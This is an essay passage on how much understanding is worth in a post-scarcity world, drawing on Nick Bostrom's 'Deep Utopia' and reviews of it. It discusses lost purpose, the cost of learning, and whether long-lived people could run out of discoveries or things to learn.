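How much understanding is worth also depends on what people would have to give up for it. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that humanity develops superintelligent AI safely, governs it well and uses its wealth wisely, until nobody's effort serves any practical purpose. He calls this condition "post-instrumentality". As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, most earlier utopias were "shallow" by comparison, because people in them still fell ill and merely had better health care. Bostrom thinks that the things people must do to survive hold their lives together like an "exoskeleton" (The Cognitive Revolution, *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*), and he asks what happens to purpose and achievement without it.

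People give up much less to gain understanding in such a world. Nobody is dying of the disease, so a woman who spends an afternoon learning how its cure works gives up only another pleasant way to spend it. The alternatives are then often equally good in other respects, and even someone who values understanding only as a tiebreaker would have reason to choose it. In a poor society, people might sensibly give up a great deal of understanding to save lives.

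Abundance does not solve every problem in Bostrom's world. Bayesian Investor's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) reports that Bostrom's book spends many pages on whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. Opportunities for discovery are clearly at risk. If there were a thousand deep laws of nature and eight billion people, and each law had one discoverer, at most one person in eight million could be the first to find one, even if AI systems left them all to humans. Understanding would not run out in the same way, because all eight billion people could learn every law.

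But a single person who lived for a thousand years could run out of things to learn. Studying 10,000 solutions full-time would take her only twenty years, and she would then want new laws and new mathematics. In the opaque future, she could learn everything that humans understand in a few centuries, and only machines would know the rest. People who live for eighty years would rarely get that far.
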